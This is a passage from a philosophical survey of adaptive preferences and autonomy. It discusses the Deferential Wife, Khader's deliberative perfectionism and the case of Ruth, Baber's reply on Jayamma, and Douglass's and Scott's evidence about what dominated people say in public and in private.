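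Westlund has to accept the uncomfortable result that people who have fully absorbed an oppressive norm can be autonomous. Such people are often very good at explaining the norm, and Benson's student could probably defend her beauty treatments with confidence. Westlund would reply that it is disrespectful to treat a woman's submission as proof that she does not govern herself if she has thought about it and can say why she submits.

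Uma Narayan sets a lower standard than any of these philosophers. She requires only that the person be a normal adult whom nobody literally coerces. Her standard comes from a discussion of the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. The women acknowledge that seclusion severely limits their education and movement and makes them depend on men. They also see benefits in veiling, which shows their modesty and gives them a higher standing than other Muslim women. Narayan thinks it is wrong to treat them as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". They recognize both the drawbacks and the benefits of their position, and unlike Elster's fox, they do not talk themselves out of wanting what they lack.

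Knowing what they give up by veiling doesn't make the exchange fair to the women, who gain standing from the veil only because their neighbours reward it. But Narayan mainly wants to limit the state's power to override people's choices, and a low standard makes sense for that purpose. If officials could interfere whenever they doubted that a woman's values were really her own, hardly anyone's choices would be safe. A low standard is less useful for judging how far someone governs her life. By Narayan's standard, the Deferential Wife and the woman who moved to the new city because she herself wanted the job there are both autonomous.

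### Babbitt, Benson and Oshana on doubting it

Susan Babbitt denies that the Deferential Wife's approval of her own life shows that she is autonomous. Servility is so habitual with her that it defines who she is, and Babbitt thinks the concept of autonomy does not apply to such a self. Even if the Deferential Wife reasoned well, knew all the facts and vividly imagined an independent life, she would still choose deference. If so, Arneson's way of correcting people's preferences would confirm hers. Babbitt thinks only something like a conversion, a change in the wife's sense of who she is, would enable her to choose what is in her interests.

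Babbitt has to accept that other people can know a woman's interests better than she does, even when she is fully informed. Babbitt must also explain why choosing against one's interests is a failure to govern oneself, since people who take up smoking knowing the risks are generally making their own choice, even though it is a bad one.

Benson looks instead for damage to a person's sense of her own worth. He imagines an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her temperament as a mental disorder. She trusts him, and the medical establishment of the day agrees with him, so she has seemingly good reasons to believe the diagnosis. She can still reason, but she comes to feel incompetent and disoriented. Benson concludes that she has lost autonomy because she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for what she does.

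This is a convincing account of that woman, but the Deferential Wife is proud of her life. Benson can say that her pride in serving well hides a belief that her own judgement counts for little. That may be true, but he would need evidence for it. A wife who ran a household superbly in her husband's interests might not doubt her competence at all. Benson's view is weakly substantive, since it requires a particular attitude towards oneself but doesn't rule out any choice, so he would have to count her as autonomous.

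Marina Oshana thinks it is a mistake to focus on the Deferential Wife's state of mind. She writes that the wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". In another of her examples, a woman under the Taliban cannot earn her own living, has no legal custody of her children and may travel only with a male relative and with permission. Oshana holds that this woman lacks autonomy whether or not she is content, because someone else controls the direction of her life. Conversely, she counts a newly released prisoner who is competent to run his life as autonomous, even if he would rather go back to his cell.

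Oshana's view explains well why Ellen lacks autonomy, but it may not explain what is wrong with the Deferential Wife once Garnett has removed every outside pressure. If the wife could start deciding for herself tomorrow and her husband could do nothing about it, she is in much the same position as the released prisoner. Oshana could answer that the prisoner has left his prison, while the wife still lives under her husband's direction. But then her own willingness keeps her there, and Oshana wanted to avoid that explanation. Christman also objects that Oshana has built a political ideal of equality into the meaning of autonomy. Oshana must say that a thoughtful woman who joins a strict religious order, and is glad she did, governs her life less than she did before.

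The claim that accepting subordination can be reasonable and one's own is not obviously absurd. Garnett argues that someone can choose deference autonomously and still end up with a less autonomous life. He thinks both kinds of theory face a dilemma. If self-government is government by a person's real self, no theorist can rule out deference, because people differ so much that a real self could contain almost anything. If it is something else, such as having correct values, the theorist has to explain why that counts as self-government.

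Garnett's own answer relies on the nature of deference. A deferential person treats someone else's desires as weighty reasons for acting, whatever those desires are. The Deferential Wife chooses the blue dress because her husband prefers it, not because she trusts his taste, and she would have had the same reason to choose the yellow one if he had preferred that. Her decision to live like this may be entirely hers, but from then on he makes many of the decisions within her life. Garnett compares such a life to a ghost-written book.

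This seems the best way to reconcile the two sides. It lets Friedman and Narayan say that nobody is entitled to overrule the Deferential Wife, and it lets Oshana say that something is missing from her life. But someone who doesn't value directing her own life may reasonably doubt that she is worse off without it.

### Baber on what Jayamma would rather have

Harriet Baber also wants to take poor women seriously, but she thinks most of them do not prefer the lives they put up with. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (Baber 2017) argues that critics of preference satisfaction have confused preferring something with desiring it. Elster and Nussbaum treat desires as cravings, which people feel and find frustrating when unmet. Baber defines a preference as a disposition to choose. A person prefers x to y if she would choose x after proper deliberation and with all the relevant information. She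 may not know she has this preference. Someone who chooses to study Spanish may prefer Sanskrit without ever having heard of it.

Baber uses her own diet as one example. She has trained herself to stop craving cheese, and at the supermarket she goes straight to the vegetables. But she would still eat cheese if it didn't make her gain weight. Because she still has that preference, an effective treatment for her metabolism would make her better off in a way that losing the craving did not.

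She describes Jayamma, the worker at the brick kiln, in the same way. Jayamma's ranking is

better job, no frustration ≻ present job, no frustration ≻ present job, frustration.

Baber argues that Jayamma, a kiln worker, would prefer a better outcome but settles for her job because she cannot get one. Nussbaum thought that Jayamma seemed to lack any sense that the kiln was wronging her. Baber calls this highly speculative and argues that Jayamma could see what happened to other women in her position and reasonably concluded that she would not do any better. On Baber's view, a utilitarian has no reason to approve of the kiln's wages, because Jayamma would be better off with an outcome she ranks higher. Society should therefore give her more options rather than praise her for choosing the least bad one.

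Baber's view is a good reply to the complaint that anyone can satisfy a person's wishes by reducing them. It also changes what counts as adaptation. When the fox jumps for grapes that have come within reach, Elster takes this as a sign that the fox's preference had shifted and has now shifted back. Baber concludes that the fox preferred the grapes all along and deceived himself. She would say the same of Ellen if Ellen would take up medicine once the schools opened. On Baber's view, the women in Andhra Pradesh likewise preferred clean water before anyone told them about it, so they needed information, not a cure for deformed preferences. She allows that some people really have adapted but thinks they are less common than philosophers suppose.

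But nobody offered Jayamma a better job, so Baber is speculating too. Her guess is probably the better one, because few people refuse higher pay for lighter work. Such a guess is less secure about marriage, religion or a way of life, where accepting a new option may mean giving up an old identity. *Beyond Adaptive Preferences* questions the more general assumption that people naturally move away from subordination and towards flourishing unless something is imposed on them. It allows that impositions explain some of women's complicity in their own subordination but denies that they explain all of it. If that is right, better information and more options will not always lead women to choose differently.

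Baber also has trouble explaining why Jayamma's unmet preferences matter more than anyone else's. She says that preference rankings have no top, because things could always be better. The kiln's owner would no doubt prefer a larger house. Their rankings show that Jayamma and the owner would both be better off with more, but not who would gain more, and Baber distrusts comparisons of how strongly people desire things. To put Jayamma first, Baber needs either a way to compare their gains or a principle of fairness.

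Baber also has to accept that satisfying a well-informed preference for subordination makes a person better off. If Babbitt is right that the Deferential Wife would go on choosing deference even if she knew all the facts, Baber cannot condemn the marriage on the basis of the wife's own preferences. Baber values autonomy only as a means to getting what one prefers.

### Bruckner on wanting what one can get

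Donald Bruckner (2009, *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences*) argues that many adaptive preferences that other philosophers had dismissed as irrational sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He includes preferences that fitted a person's options from the start, as well as those that changed when her options did. For example, a keen sailor might move far inland for work, take up climbing, and no longer miss boats after a year. She would gain nothing by pining for the sea, and her love of climbing gives her a good reason to spend her weekends on it.

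Elster would prefer that a woman who accepts subordination had changed her desires on purpose. But Baber points out that adapting unintentionally takes less effort than planning one's character, and may work just as well. That is a fair point if the only question is how to avoid frustration.

Bruckner defends only some adaptive preferences, and he separates the rational from the irrational by how the person herself appraises them. The sailor can consider her love of climbing and approve of it. This respects the person's judgement, but the Deferential Wife would also approve of her preferences without hesitation. Bruckner's test has the same problem as Frankfurt's, because the standards by which someone appraises her preferences may have adapted too.

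Adapting can also be rational for each person even when everyone would be better off if nobody did. Suppose that twenty women work at a kiln. The owner will raise their wages if ten or more refuse to work, but he will dismiss those who refuse if there are fewer. The women have only ever seen small protests, so each correctly expects that she would lose her job if she refused. Each therefore has good reason to stop thinking about higher wages. But if all twenty do so, no organiser will find ten willing to act, and wages will stay the same. Sen's claim that inequality survives by making allies of deprived people can therefore be true even if none of those people are irrational.

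Bruckner can consistently say that each woman's preference is reasonable and that her employer ought to pay her more. A contented worker has done the best she could with the options her employer gave her, and it would be odd if he could cite her good sense in his defence.

### What a survey found about a woman who stays

The philosopher James Stacey Taylor has called adaptive preferences "paradigmatically nonautonomous", but many non-philosophers seem to disagree. In *Adaptive Preferences*, Chakrabarty, Eskins and colleagues (2024) surveyed laypeople about a story in which a woman endures domestic violence, varying the story's cultural setting. They examined whether respondents attributed adaptive attitudes to her and, if so, whether they saw these attitudes as rational, free and an expression of who she was. They also asked what the right course of action was and who was to blame.

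Respondents often attributed adaptive attitudes to the woman, and they tended to regard those attitudes as rational, free and reflective of her identity, a view closer to Friedman's and Baber's than to Babbitt's. Respondents' gender and political orientation affected their judgments, but changing the cultural setting had no effect. Narayan and others have worried that Western readers are quick to see women in other cultures as dupes. The survey results show no sign of this, although people may be more careful in answering a questionnaire than in ordinary life.

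Both sides in the debate about autonomy appeal to what seems obvious about cases like this one, but the survey suggests that not everybody finds it obvious that a woman who accepts abuse has lost control of her life. Lay opinion still cannot settle whether she is free. If most people thought that a hypnotist's victim was free, few philosophers would give up the objection to Frankfurt. Gaitán, Aguiar and Viciana (2024), in *The Experimental Turn in Moral and Political Philosophy*, note that the limitations of short stories and surveys have led researchers to look for more reliable ways of measuring such intuitions. A reader of a short story about a marriage also has to guess at the woman's money, her children and her chances of getting away, and Baber's argument depends on those facts.

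Chakrabarty and colleagues also found some tendency to blame the victim. Taking people at their word carries this danger, because someone who hears that a woman stayed freely and for good reasons may conclude that she is responsible for what happened next. Friedman and Baber are not committed to that conclusion, since a husband who hits his wife is responsible for the violence even if she has excellent reasons for staying.

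### Dorsey on whether adaptation explains anything

If some adaptive preferences are autonomous and rational, perhaps philosophers should stop treating adaptation as the problem. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) argues that if the usual examples are troubling, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He takes no stand on whether they are troubling.

The cases already discussed suggest that adaptation is neither enough to make a preference objectionable nor necessary for it. The short athlete and the inland sailor have adapted, and hardly anyone worries about them. The Deferential Wife, as Garnett describes her, would defer to her husband even if she had every other option. Her preference is not a response to a lack of alternatives, yet many people find it disturbing. When a preference does seem objectionable, critics can usually point to something other than adaptation,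 such as the Andhra Pradesh women's ignorance about their water or Jayamma's unequal pay.

A critic could reply that a cause need not be necessary or sufficient to explain something. Smoking explains many cases of lung cancer, even though many smokers never get it and some people who have never smoked do. Perhaps adaptation does harm only in combination with injustice. Dorsey's defenders would then ask what harm it adds to the injustice. If Jayamma had resented her wages every day, they would have been just as unfair, and she would have been less happy.

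Knowing how a woman's preference arose does bear on what her contentment proves, as Mill's argument about upbringing showed. Similarly, a doctor who learns that a patient has taken a strong painkiller stops treating the absence of pain as a sign that the leg isn't broken. The painkiller did not break the leg, and the leg may be fine, but the doctor will order an X-ray. Dorsey could accept this and still deny that adaptation makes a preference bad. He gives philosophers a reason to stop using "adaptive" as a criticism, but not to stop asking how a preference arose.

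### When disabled people say that their lives are good

In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), Elizabeth Barnes warns that non-disabled people can dismiss disabled people's reports of good lives by calling their preferences "adaptive". Disabled people would seem to know best what it is like to live with their conditions. Yet someone who already thinks of disability as a misfortune can treat that experience as a reason to distrust them, since people in hardship often come to terms with it. Such a person can then take reports of greater contentment as evidence of more thorough adaptation.

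This reasoning is circular if it rests only on the assumption that disability makes a life go badly, because the disabled person denies this. A hostile majority could use the same reasoning to dismiss a gay man who says he is glad to be gay. It also applies to people who can hear, most of whom have never lived without hearing and have grown used to the life they have. If familiarity discredits a deaf woman's preference for her life, it should cast some doubt on her hearing neighbour's preference for his.

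The widows near Calcutta were different because a doctor could examine them and find an illness they hadn't reported. An examination can show that a woman is deaf, which nobody disputes, but not that her life is worse for it. Unless a critic has evidence of that besides his own dislike of the idea of being deaf, he has no good reason to prefer his guess to her report.

Barnes's warning is consistent with some reports being less reliable than others. A disabled man who depends on a carer may be afraid to complain about her, just as Ellen may be afraid to complain about her husband, and he may never have heard of equipment that would let him live alone. Someone can investigate these specific doubts by talking to him in private or showing him the equipment. A good life with a disability also does not excuse other people's failures to accommodate it. If a woman who uses a wheelchair sincerely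 says that she is happy and would not change her body, a council can believe her but must still build the ramp.

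## Khader's account of adaptation without loss of agency

Aid workers often meet people who are badly off but defend the arrangement that keeps them so. Serene Khader, a philosopher at the City University of New York, wrote *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) about such cases, mostly among poor women in the global South. She thinks public institutions should sometimes try to change what these women prefer, but should treat them as reasonable agents throughout.

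In an invented case, Ruth cooks for her husband and three children, serves them first and eats what is left. The house has enough food for everybody, but Ruth is underweight and anaemic. Her neighbours gossip about women who don't eat last. Ruth says that a good mother eats last and that she wouldn't have it any other way.

### Three conditions

Khader calls a preference like Ruth's an *inappropriately adaptive preference* if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, formed under conditions that do not favour basic flourishing, and is one that "we believe people might be persuaded to transform" if they examined it and lived under better conditions. Ann Cudd's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* quotes these conditions from the book.

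*Flourishing* means living well by a standard that doesn't depend on the person's agreement, and "basic" limits the standard to a minimum, such as having enough to eat. Ruth falls below that minimum, but the short athlete who took up chess doesn't, so Khader doesn't object to the athlete's new preference, although it formed in much the same way as the fox's. Khader also drops most of Elster's requirements. An inappropriately adaptive preference need not involve disparaging what one can't have, nor need it be irrational or unconscious. Ruth, for example, may have thought for years about eating last.

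The condition about origins excludes harmful preferences that people form in comfort, such as a prosperous student's taste for cigarettes. Khader avoids saying that bad conditions cause the preference, because she doesn't want to describe Ruth as merely their product. Her definition can therefore include preferences that only coincide with bad conditions, as when a person grows up poor and takes up a dangerous sport for reasons unrelated to poverty. In 2012 Khader restated the definition with a causal link to oppression. The link holds, for example, if the preference would disappear were the person to have better conditions or know more facts.

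The condition about change requires an observer to make a prediction. If Ruth would still eat too little after years among people who didn't care when she ate, her preference is not inappropriately adaptive, however thin she is. This resembles Elster's test of whether a preference reverses when the options change, except that Khader allows for persuasion as well as new options. A worker usually has to guess the result before anything has changed.

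| Preference | At odds with basic flourishing? | Formed under bad conditions? | Likely to change under better ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's for eating last | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| The athlete's for chess | No | No | No |
| The student's for smoking | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| A poor nun's for severe fasting | Yes | Yes | No |
| The adapted Ellen's for marriage over medicine | Probably not | Partly | Perhaps |

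The last row shows how far Khader has moved from Elster. Elster would regard the adapted Ellen as a clear case of lost autonomy. But she is well fed, loved and busy, and a life without a profession hardly falls below a basic minimum. Khader's definition therefore probably doesn't cover a wife who has merely stopped wanting to be a doctor, though it might cover one who preferred to have no legal claim to her own children.

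### Why Khader does not blame a lack of autonomy

Khader argued in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* (2009) that theories of autonomy pick out the wrong preferences and give public institutions bad guidance, although they seem to let officials criticise a preference without taking a view about how people ought to live. Ruth's case shows how the first problem can arise. If she has reflected carefully on motherhood, she passes most procedural tests, even though she is starving in a house full of food. A man who has never thought about what he eats for breakfast may do worse on the same tests, although his preference is no cause for concern.

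Khader also thinks it is insulting to diagnose a lack of autonomy. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, an essay for the magazine *The Philosopher*, she points out that people defer to one another's decisions largely because they see those decisions as the person's own, so calling a woman's decision non-autonomous removes that reason to listen to her. Khader compares a girl who has learned that women should not earn money with a boy who has learned that he should earn it because he is male. Both absorbed what the people around them believed. She finds it strange to say that the girl lacks autonomy and the boy doesn't, when the girl just had the bad luck to grow up among beliefs that devalue her.

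The essay's main example is girls who leave school early to marry. They may be leaving because there are no decent jobs for those who finish, or because somebody is hurting them at school. Policymakers who assume instead that the girls can't imagine another future will try to raise their aspirations. If the girls left for either of those reasons, a programme that refuses them small loans punishes them for a sensible choice, and one that keeps them in a violent classroom harms them more. Khader wants early school-leaving to end, but she thinks removing the option of marriage makes sense only if the girl gets another realistic option and recognises it as one.

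Khader's *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) turns this into an argument against theories like Oshana's, on which decent social conditions are part of autonomy itself. If autonomy gives people authority over their own lives, and oppressed people have less autonomy by definition, then oppressed people have a weaker claim to run their own lives than their oppressors do. Reformers who accept this will also lose information, because poor women who resist a reform have often noticed a drawback that its designers missed.

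Cudd objects that Khader draws a conclusion about what autonomy is from premises about what it would be useful or decent to tell people. It might be wrong to urge a woman to abandon her culture even if that culture has made her less autonomous. Khader's 2020 article contains the reply that feminists' intuitions about these cases conflict too much to settle the matter, and that philosophers use "autonomy" as a technical term to decide whose choices others must respect, so it is fair to judge a definition by how well it serves that purpose. This reply works against anyone who uses the term that way. Oshana, however, could say that she is only describing who directs Ruth's life, and that nobody else may take over even if her husband largely directs it now. She and Khader would then disagree mostly about a word, but the word matters because many officials who are told that a woman is "not autonomous"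 will act before they hear that this doesn't entitle them to take over.

### How outsiders get it wrong

Khader describes three mistakes that outsiders are likely to make. One is *psychologizing the structural*, or reading a choice among bad options as a sign of what someone wants overall. Baber made a similar complaint about Nussbaum's treatment of Jayamma.

Another mistake is to overlook an imposed trade-off, because the outsider treats flourishing as a single quantity instead of several goods that can conflict. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV by having unprotected sex to avoid angering her husband. She is protecting her income and physical safety, and a course in assertiveness would do little for either. She is not indifferent to the disease or too timid to speak. Cudd finds the example odd, since the woman seems to be choosing the lesser evil, but agrees the choice is rational.

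Such trade-offs also occur in rich countries. In a 2020 article, Khader describes Lydia, a lawyer of colour who straightens her hair, buys expensive clothes and asserts herself only indirectly, because colleagues will otherwise think her less competent or more hostile. Complying gets her better cases but may strengthen the expectation that women like her should comply. Refusing would damage her career and, if she refused alone, would probably change nothing. Khader calls such sets of options tragic because oppressed people often have to choose between their own well-being and opposing the subordination of their group.

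The remaining mistake is confusing difference with deprivation. In *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory, and "Other" Women's Power* (2017), Khader imagines someone from a rice-eating country who concludes that everybody is entitled to rice, when what she has in mind is adequate nutrition. An outsider can make the same mistake about Ruth, who eats last but may still eat well, as the cook does in many families. Readers who pictured Ruth in a village in India supplied that detail themselves, and it may have made her deference seem more complete than her own words did. Khader reports that the scholar Sondra Hale once told an American audience about Sudanese women's high rates of employment and political representation in the 1960s, but the audience was so fixed on infibulation, a severe form of genital cutting, that it could not take in the rest of her evidence.

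In 2013 Khader considered these mistakes in relation to a stereotype that poor women accept deprivation because their culture has distorted nearly all their values. She distinguished such distortion from cases that only look like it, such as trade-offs. A woman whose values were that distorted would not see her hunger as a loss, whereas a woman making a trade-off knows what she is giving up. Other cases fall in between. Khader had argued in the 2011 book that people usually fail to want their own good only in some respects. Ruth might accept hunger and still fight hard for her wages. Cudd doubts that Sen or Nussbaum ever denied this, but the point is useful because a worker trying to help Ruth can start from what she already claims for herself.

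Khader says that a choice can be rational and still reflect an inappropriately adaptive preference, and that workers should then try to change only the conditions. Cudd asks why anyone should call the preference inappropriate if nothing is wrong with it. She seems right to object. A woman who eats last because her husband would otherwise hit her prefers hunger to a beating, as most people would.

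### What the worker may do about Ruth

Khader calls her procedure *deliberative perfectionism*. A perfectionist holds that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. The procedure is deliberative because the outsider starts with only a vague idea of those things and works out with the people concerned what that idea means in their case and what to do about it.

Suppose a worker from a nutrition programme visits Ruth's house and notices that everyone looks healthy except her. The worker's vague idea of flourishing includes having enough to eat, which justifies a suspicion and a conversation, but not yet a diagnosis. The worker should find out how much Ruth eats, what Ruth thinks about it, and what would happen if she sat down to eat with the others.

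| Ruth's explanation | What it suggests | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| She eats plenty while she cooks | A different custom, and perhaps an illness | A blood test |
| Her husband would hit her | An imposed trade-off | Protection and an income of her own |
| Women need less food than men | A factual mistake | Information about anaemia |
| Her hunger matters less than theirs | A distorted value, perhaps only about food | Discussion, beginning with what she does claim for herself |

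Ruth and the worker then choose the aim and the means together. The worker knows more about iron deficiency, while Ruth knows what her husband and neighbours will do. Ruth might want tablets and a midday meal at the clinic, and ask the worker not to lecture her husband. Khader thinks this joint choice answers most of the charge of paternalism, because nobody is imposing on Ruth a life she had no part in choosing.

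If Ruth listens to everything and still refuses, that is some evidence that her preference would survive better conditions, and so was never inappropriately adaptive. The evidence is weak while the neighbours are still gossiping. The worker can try to improve Ruth's conditions and leave the offer of a meal open, but the procedure does not permit her to make Ruth eat.

Khader admits that some people really do not prefer to flourish, and that these cases are difficult for her. Cudd suggests considering how their preferences harm others by reinforcing oppression. This is persuasive if Ruth also feeds her daughter after her sons. It is riskier if the supposed harm is only that Ruth sets a bad example, because a worker could then press the hungriest woman in the village to take on the burden of reforming it. In her 2020 article, Khader warns against placing that burden on the victims of oppression.

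### Terlazzo's account, and a mixed one

Rosa Terlazzo thinks a theory of adaptive preferences should be about autonomy after all. In *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (2016), she defends what she calls an indirectly substantive account, which specifies the kinds of options a person must have but leaves her free to prefer anything. According to her thesis, *Adaptive preferences and children's options*, a preference is autonomous, and deserves full deference, only if the person formed it after exposure to alternatives that were both live and valuable. An option is live, roughly, if she can seriously imagine taking it.

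If Ruth would go on eating last no matter how much freedom she had, Khader would not count her preference as inappropriately adaptive, even now. Terlazzo would count it as adaptive until Ruth had actually had a good alternative and reflected on it. A worker can apply Terlazzo's test more easily, because she can find out what options Ruth has had but can only guess what Ruth would do with others. But under this test very few preferences of very poor women will receive full deference, which is close to what Khader found objectionable in Oshana. Terlazzo softens this by asking institutions to respect the preferences adults have already formed, including adaptive ones, and to concentrate on preventing children from forming adaptive preferences. On that approach, a school that serves boys and girls lunch at the same table might do more for Ruth's daughter than a worker should try to do for Ruth.

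Terlazzo's case against perfectionism rests on a distinction she drew in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (2014). A state shows people *primary recognition respect* when it lets them live by their own convictions. It shows them *secondary recognition respect* when it also avoids treating those convictions as worthless for conflicting with an official list of goods. She argues that Nussbaum's account provides only primary respect, and that the criticism extends to Khader's. Even if the worker never forces Ruth to eat, she still treats Ruth's ideal of motherhood as a problem to be solved.

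That is a fair description of the worker's attitude, and Ruth might well resent it. But Terlazzo's account also requires somebody to decide which alternatives are valuable. Officials would then judge what Ruth could have had instead of what she wants, which she may not find much more respectful.

A later critic of both accounts has proposed combining them. The critic's best point is that Khader relies on autonomy when she requires that the preference would change under good conditions. Ruth's hunger would be just as bad for her if she would keep her preference under good conditions, so a pure theory of flourishing has no reason to exempt the preference. Whether she would keep it matters only because the preference would then really be her own. On the critic's combined theory, others may question a preference only if it is at odds with basic flourishing and the person had no live alternative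 that she herself thought worth considering. They therefore may not question the preference of a clinically depressed man who has seriously considered treatment and declined it, whatever they think of his options.

The critic concedes that this theory is a weaker political tool than one requiring the alternatives to be good, but accepts this weakness because respect should come first. If Ruth has seriously considered eating with her family, the worker has to leave her preference alone. The worker could still object to the neighbours' gossip, but not by calling Ruth's preference adaptive.

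### When the preference is a value

Khader's method depends on conversation, which can do harm. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020), an article in the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia*, supports her general approach but proposes replacing the word "preferences" with "beliefs", "choices", "desires" and "values". Ruth's idea that women need less food is a belief, and she could give it up quickly. Serving herself last to avoid a beating is a choice. Not feeling like eating much is a desire. Her conviction that a good mother eats last is a value, and it may help give her life meaning.

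The article argues that attempts to change adaptive values are likely to set a person against herself, causing distress and reducing her agency, which the intervention was supposed to protect. The problem is worst with *sacred values*, which a community treats as infinitely valuable. Deliberating about a sacred value, or comparing it with anything else, already violates it. If eating last is sacred to Ruth, asking her how much hunger it is worth is a little like asking a parent to name a price for a child. The question itself may injure her, however respectful the worker is.

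This is a prediction about what usually happens, and people do sometimes give up sacred values and are glad afterwards. But their gladness is hard to interpret. Terlazzo argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018) that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from one point in her life and unobjectionable from another, because some experiences transform the person who is judging. An older Ruth might think her sacrifices were a waste, while the younger Ruth would have thought the older one selfish. If adding iron to the flour would cure the anaemia, the worker had better start there, because that doesn't require anyone to settle what a good mother does.

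### Whether people can agree on basic flourishing

In 2011 Khader defended her idea of flourishing by arguing that it is too vague and minimal to belong to any one culture, and that respectful discussion can find common ground about the rest. Probably no culture regards anaemia as good, but people who agree that hunger is bad may still disagree about whether honour or salvation is worth going hungry for. Because the standard is vague, Ruth would have to settle that disagreement with a visitor who controls the programme's money. Jaggar's worry about unequal discussion applies here as much as it did to Nussbaum's list.

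In her later work, Khader relies less on a picture of the good life. According to a symposium abstract listed on PhilPeople, her book *Decolonizing Universalism* aims at a feminism that is both universalist and anti-imperialist, with opposition to sexist oppression at its core. That core does not include freeing women from tradition. In a *Featured Philosopher* post (2017), Khader traces the ideal of freedom from tradition partly to Mill, who often treated tradition as an obstacle to individuality. Her 2017 article also discusses French critics of the Muslim headscarf, who assumed that equality requires women to show their faces and bodies in public. She cites the historian Joan Scott, who thinks both the French and the Muslim conventions are patriarchal.

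The same article recommends asking, as Sen does, whether a particular change would reduce injustice, without first agreeing on what a perfectly just society looks like. Ruth, her neighbours and the worker might all accept that girls should get as much meat as boys while disagreeing about nearly everything else. But people often find it harder to agree about equality than about food. Ruth's husband may admit that she shouldn't be ill but deny that a wife honoured for serving others is in any way inferior to him.

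Women can also flourish more while becoming less equal. In *Empowerment Through Self-Subordination?* (2014), Khader argues that women can become better off by taking on subordinate roles, and that anti-poverty schemes may strengthen those roles by attaching new rewards to them. For example, if a lender favours wives with a reputation for obedience, Ruth might get a loan, eat better and obey more. Her preference for obedience would then conflict less with basic flourishing, so the 2011 definition would give the worker less reason for concern. Other borrowers only pretend to be obedient. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* (2020) argues that neither Nussbaum nor Baber explains these women well, because a life of pretence blurs the line between choosing rationally and rationalizing, and so keeps them from emancipating themselves.

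Khader's *Why Is Oppression Wrong?* (2024) lets her object to Ruth's position even after the loan. Many philosophers say that oppression is wrong because it reduces freedom. Khader replies that oppression often works by shaping what people want, through processes that are hard to tell apart from ordinary upbringing. Anyone who relies on freedom must therefore ignore this kind of oppression or condemn most upbringing, including that of the men who benefit, since the division of labour between the sexes shapes their wants too. Khader argues instead that oppression is wrong because it is an affront to equality. This account also covers the adapted Ellen, whom the 2011 definition seemed to miss. The marriage laws rank Ellen below her husband however well she lives and whatever she has come to want, so Khader can condemn them without faulting Ellen's preference for her marriage.

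## Whether the dominated are content, and whether it lasts when conditions change

Khader can condemn the marriage laws whatever Ellen feels about them, but nobody can tell by argument alone which of the four histories is Ellen's. Historians and social scientists have some evidence about real people in her position, and it is best for those who had a safe place to complain or whose circumstances changed while someone was still asking them questions.

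### Slaves who praised their masters

Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, wrote in *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, an American Slave* (1845) that slaves who are asked about their condition "almost universally say they are contented", partly because they could be punished for complaining. Colonel Edward Lloyd, on whose plantation Douglass lived for two years as a child, owned so many slaves that some didn't know him by sight. Douglass had heard that Lloyd once met one of them on the road and asked whether the colonel treated him well. The man said no. A few weeks later, his overseer told him that Lloyd was selling him to a Georgia trader for finding fault with his master, and the man never saw his family again. Slaveholders also sent spies among their slaves.

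Douglass was writing to end slavery, and he got some details wrong. He put the number of slaves on the home plantation at three or four hundred, while Lloyd's records for 1824 show 181. The story about the road was second-hand, but even if it never happened, any slave who believed it had the same reason to keep quiet.

Besides this concealment, Douglass describes sincere praise of masters. While he was a slave, people often asked him whether he had a kind master. He never said no, and he didn't think he was lying, because he measured his master's kindness against that of other slaveholders nearby. His answer resembles Ellen's under compromise, since he was comparing the masters he might have had. Other slaves sincerely thought their own master better than the rest, sometimes when he was worse. Lloyd's slaves fought a neighbour's slaves over whose master was the greater man, although both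 groups cursed their masters when they weren't comparing them.

In the North, Douglass met people who took slaves' singing as evidence of their happiness. He replies that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. He relies on his own experience, though he admits that he didn't understand the songs while he was a slave. He also heard joy in them. The singers he remembered best were on their way to fetch the monthly food allowance from Lloyd's main farm, an errand that slaves competed for because it got them out of the fields and showed that an overseer trusted them. They may well have been glad about the errand.

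Years later, in Baltimore, Douglass was finding his own work as a ship's caulker and earning six to nine dollars a week, all of which he had to hand over to his master. He had never been so comfortable, and he thought about freedom more than ever. At an earlier shipyard he had been so afraid for his life that he "almost forgot" his liberty. He concluded that to keep a slave contented, a master has to make him thoughtless, so that he can see no inconsistency in slavery. Douglass was only one man, and an unusual one, but if he was at all typical in this respect, complaints will be rarest where slaves are worst off, and ranking plantations by how much the slaves complain could get the order backwards.

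### Scott on what people say out of hearing

The political scientist James C. Scott built a general theory on cases like these in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). He calls what subordinates and rulers say in front of each other the *public transcript*, and what subordinates say among themselves the *hidden transcript*. As Diggit Magazine's *Hidden transcripts* explains, a ruling ideology that everyone seems to accept may be only the public transcript. *Concealed dissent*, the discontent that people hide from those with power over them, can show in behaviour as well as in talk. In an essay on everyday resistance, Scott lists foot-dragging and false compliance among the weapons of people who can't risk open defiance.

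Scott distinguishes two versions of the idea that subordinates come to accept their position. On the thick version, they believe in the values that justify it. On the thin version, they only think it is inevitable. He finds the thin version more plausible, but doubts that even these people stop imagining alternatives. Serfs and slaves, for example, had carnivals in which servants ruled for a day, and prophecies in which the last would be first. If Scott is right, concealment and compromise are common among the oppressed, and adaptation is rare.

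Scott doubts the thick version but allows two exceptions. One is people who expect to have power over others later, as a young wife might expect to rule her own daughters-in-law. The other is people so isolated and closely watched that they have nowhere to talk freely. Mill's description of Victorian wives nearly fits this second exception. Slaves on Lloyd's plantation could go back to their quarters in the evening and curse him. The closest Ellen comes to this is talking to a sister or a friend, perhaps with her husband in the next room. Scott's evidence therefore gives more reason to suspect that she has never had the chance to find out what she thinks than that she is hiding something.

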